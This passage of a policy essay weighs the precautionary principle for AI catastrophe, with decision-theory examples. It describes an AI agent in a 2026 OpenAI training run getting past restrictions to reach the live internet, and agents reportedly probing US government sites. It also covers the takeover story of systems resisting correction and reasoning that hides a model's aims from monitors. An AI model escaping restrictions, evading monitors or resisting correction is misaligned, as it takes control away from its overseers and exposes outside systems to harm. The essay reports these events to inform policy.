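Defenders of a reversed burden of proof want developers to demonstrate safety to a set standard before going ahead, instead of critics having to demonstrate danger to a set standard before the government can step in. They don't ask for certainty that a product is harmless, which no developer could provide. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company will study its product if it has to show the product is safe, but has a reason not to if it may sell until somebody proves harm. She suggests sharing the burden, so that critics must offer some evidence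 of serious harm and developers must supply information about what they are building. That seems sensible for AI, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is either paralysing or empty. If every possible risk to health calls for regulation, the principle forbids both regulating a new medicine, because patients may die waiting for it, and leaving it unregulated, because it may poison them. If the principle means only that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction, he argues, everybody already agrees with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders reply that most versions apply only to grave dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Not everybody follows the weak version, either. In many past cases, opponents of regulation argued that a harmful activity should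 be left alone because there was no conclusive proof of harm.

The philosopher Daniel Steel looked at cases that critics had described as excessive precaution. In many of them, no regulation had followed. In others, the rules were mild and easy to undo, such as a warning label on American products that contained saccharin. He concludes that needless delay has been the more common and more serious mistake. His cases are a good argument for acting early on a suspect chemical, but they are less relevant to a long halt to AI development, which would cost far more than a label and might be hard to undo.

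### Plausible dangers

No government takes precautions against every imaginable disaster. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Supporters of the precautionary principle therefore limit it to plausible dangers, and some have tried to define plausibility without using probabilities.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would let people choose by the worst case only if four conditions hold:

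- They can't know the probabilities, or have only very shaky ones.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that caution rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

AI catastrophe meets the first condition, and the third if extinction is one of the outcomes. The second is a problem because a patient whose illness AI might help cure cares a great deal about the possible gains. The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a halt in one country guarantees very little if another continues development. The fourth condition is the one in dispute, and Gardiner doesn't define "realistic" precisely enough to resolve it.

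In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), Henry Shue, who writes about climate change, thinks people must act promptly when the possible losses are massive, the losses pass a "threshold likelihood", and the cost of prevention isn't excessive. A danger passes the threshold if people understand well how it would come about and can see the conditions for it building up. Above the threshold, he would ignore the probability entirely, and he stresses that an unknown probability isn't necessarily small.

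Climate change easily passes the test because scientists have understood the basic physics for more than a century and can measure the carbon dioxide building up in the air. An alien invasion fails it because no known process is leading to one.

AI catastrophe is somewhere between the two. In the usual account, training gives a system goals that its developers didn't intend, the system becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, and it then resists correction until nobody can stop it. Some of the conditions seem to be building up. AI grows more capable every year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). (Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or goals differ from what its developers intended.) But the mechanism is not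 as well understood as the greenhouse effect. No theory connects the misbehaviour of today's models to a loss of control over later ones, so AI catastrophe does not yet pass Shue's test, read strictly.

New evidence could change the case for costly precautions even if the two camps still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe. The case would be much stronger if researchers showed that ordinary training regularly produces hidden goals, that these goals survive attempts to remove them, and that a system with such goals could copy itself and avoid being shut down. It would be much weaker if unintended goals became rarer as models improved, or if developers learned to find and remove them reliably. Both camps could examine this evidence themselves, which would largely meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons that people can assess.

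Shue's test still depends partly on probability. Someone who gives an AI takeover one chance in a trillion won't accept that its mechanism is well understood, and someone with enough evidence to call it plausible could probably state a rough range. Shue also acknowledges that he hasn't explained how to tell when a cost becomes excessive. His test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to take a danger seriously than for deciding whether a long halt is justified.

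### A danger that could absorb everything

Once a threat to all of humanity counts as plausible, any limit on spending to prevent it is hard to justify. The minister's precaution that costs 30 units had a break-even probability of 60% when the harm was put at 100 units. If the harm includes the loss of everyone who might ever be born, and we put it at a billion units, the break-even probability falls to 6 in 100 million.

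Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the penalty for not believing would be infinite. They add that the problem arises even without counting future generations, because a 1% risk to billions of living people is enough to make stopping AI development look like a serious option.

The philosopher Christian Munthe compares risks of human extinction to black holes because he worries that investigating and preventing them could consume unlimited resources. There is always more to learn about a danger, and any delay or expense looks small compared with the end of humanity. A government that reasoned this way could spend everything it had on the first such risk it considered, leaving nothing for the others or for clean drinking water.

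Munthe suggests two solutions. We could define a level of safety that is good enough, beyond which further precautions become much harder to justify, or we could decide in advance when a project will end and what would make us abandon it. He slightly prefers the second, because people are reluctant to start open-ended projects and reluctant to stop them once they have started. The end points can be a little arbitrary as long as they exist. For example, the minister could fund five years of research on controlling AI and promise to decide at the end of it, with whatever evidence she has then.

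### Conflicts with other reasonable rules

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some versions of the precautionary principle contradict other rules that most people accept. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) proves similar results from much weaker assumptions.

The first result concerns a principle with two parts. If one option is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than another, reject it. If both are equally likely to, treat both as acceptable. Suppose two AI policies each have a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe:

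| | Catastrophe | New cure | No cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Policy B | 1% | 33% | 66% |

Both policies are acceptable under the principle, but Policy A is clearly better because it makes the cure more likely and is otherwise identical. The obvious fix is to break ties using other considerations, and Stewart accepts that a defender of precaution might do this.

The second result is harder to avoid. It concerns a version of the principle that drops the part about ties and requires people to reject an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to catastrophe. Suppose a third policy raised the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.1% and the chance of a cure from 1% to 98%. Anyone who considers a tenth of a percentage point sufficient must reject the policy, however many people the cure would save. Stewart shows that accepting even one trade of this kind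 contradicts the principle.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) defended the principle against Peterson. Peterson had assumed that people can compare the value of any two outcomes, including fatal and non-fatal ones, but the principle's most interesting uses are in cases where they can't. Stewart's proofs work without that assumption and also allow for probabilities that nobody can compare.

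Caution can still be rational given these proofs, but its supporters must either refuse any sufficiently large increase in the risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefit, or explain how much risk a benefit can justify. Stewart considers applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The minister would first keep only the options with the best expected result at some probability in her range, then use caution to choose among them. With only two options, and the worst-case rule as the second step, this gives the same answer as the worst-case rule alone, so the top of her range would still determine how much she should pay.

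### What waiting can buy

So far, the minister has had to decide once and for all. Suppose now that she can act this year or next. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI has a hidden flaw, which would do 100 units of harm if nobody dealt with it. A precaution costing 5 units would prevent all of it. Never acting has an expected cost of 10 units, so acting now is better. But she could also wait and pay the 5 units only if the flaw appears.

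| How a flaw would first show itself | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Research finds it before it does harm | 5 | 0.5 |
| It causes an accident that costs 10 to put right | 5 | 1.5 |
| It causes the catastrophe | 5 | 10 |

If research would find the flaw, waiting leaves her only a 10% chance of having to pay 5 for the precaution. If an accident would reveal it, she has a 10% chance of paying 15, for the repairs and the precaution. In both cases she should wait. If the first sign would be the catastrophe itself, waiting is the same as never acting. When she doesn't know whether research or catastrophe would come first, she should wait only if she thinks a flaw would have less than a 47% chance of causing a catastrophe before research found it.

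The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the general idea in 1974. When people are uncertain but expect to learn more, and one of their options is irreversible, the reversible options have extra value because they keep the others available. For example, a government can't undo cutting down a rainforest, but if it leaves the forest standing, it can still cut it down next year.

Nobody can recall an open model once people around the world have downloaded it, but a developer can end a delay in publishing at any time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite restrictions on open models as an example of a measure that is hard to justify. A short delay is easier to defend than most restrictions, though, if someone uses the time to test the model.

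Precautions can be irreversible too. People who die while a halt delays a treatment will not benefit when the halt ends, and a later government might be unable to rebuild research teams that a long ban broke up. Anyone who wants to keep options open therefore has reason to prefer short, reversible measures, whether they slow AI down or allow it to continue.

Suppose the minister can order a one-year pause that costs 1 and prevents any harm during that year. If research is sure to settle the question by the end of the year, her expected cost is 1 for the pause plus 0.5 for the precaution she may then need, or 1.5 in total. If research has only an even chance of settling it, and she takes the full precaution when it doesn't, her expected cost is 3.75, still less than the 5 for taking the full precaution now. If the chance of an answer is below 22%, as it is likely to be without a research plan,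 she should skip the pause and take the full precaution at once.

Waiting for experts to agree on the probability of catastrophe is also a poor choice. Even answering one of the best questions in the 2023 collaboration would barely have narrowed the gap between the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI catastrophe, and that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Research on a narrower question, such as whether a particular model can get around its safeguards, could produce an answer within months.

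Shue adds that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster and pass without anyone noticing. In 2007, the UN's climate panel did not consider a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet likely this century. By 2014, researchers had found that the collapse was already under way and irreversible, although it would probably take 200 to 300 years. With AI, the last chance might be the training of the first system that can resist correction, which might then do no visible harm for some time. This is a reason to give the bottom row of the table more weight than a year with little visible harm would seem to justify.

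### Measures that don't need an agreed probability

Regulators often act without estimating a probability. Toxicologists usually set the safe dose of a chemical for people at one hundredth of the dose that proved acceptable in animals. Several decisions about AI in 2026 likewise depended on something other than the chance of catastrophe.

On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it had confirmed the repair and done more testing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI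 training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI didn't have to estimate the chance of catastrophe to justify this pause, because it had written down the assumptions behind its safety argument and an observed event had shown one of them to be false. The pause was also easy to reverse and had a definite purpose, consistent with the lesson of the two-period example.

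*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the company's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards committed to a rule for when to stop. Under that rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run immediately if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof on a small scale, since doubt stops the run instead of allowing it to continue.

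Such a rule works only if the sign appears before the harm and the monitors recognise it. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can miss signs because, as Fortune notes, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's actual aims. OpenAI says it designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

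A company's promise also binds only that company, which can change it. Axios reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, on the grounds that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that would call for one. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Updating old warning signs makes sense, but a company under commercial pressure could also loosen them when it revises them.

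Laws can impose duties that a company can't rewrite. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. This duty depends on an incident occurring, but whether a law covers a developer at all can depend on an amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, refers to "specific legal compute thresholds". Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but officials can check it without relying on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

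Narayanan and Kapoor say a policy should do some good even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible. Incident reports meet this test because they help developers prevent fraud, outages and other ordinary damage. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke recommend such "dual purpose" measures for climate change too.

Outside audits have a similar advantage, and they don't rely on companies to report on themselves. In September, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. Condon notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect on its systems. The public would have heard less about whatever happened if only the company had been looking. Audits also produce evidence that a government could use to explain a stricter rule.

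Governments have already restricted access to AI without an agreed probability of catastrophe. On 12 June, the United States used an export-control directive, which regulates who may receive a product, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Those who expected it later thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

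The decision to go ahead can also rest on something other than a probability. Asked in September about slowing down, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown. By the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to restrictions, people whom AI might harm could ask him to explain how he knows the fears are overblown.

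All of these measures still require some judgement. Somebody has to decide which incidents are serious and how much computing power is a lot, and a legislature that was certain AI could do no harm would have no reason to adopt them. But they cost little and do some good at almost any probability, so people who disagree about the odds can still agree on them. They will not satisfy someone who expects the first clear sign of danger to be the catastrophe itself. That person has to argue for a costly precaution now, which means persuading others that the mechanism behind the catastrophe is real.
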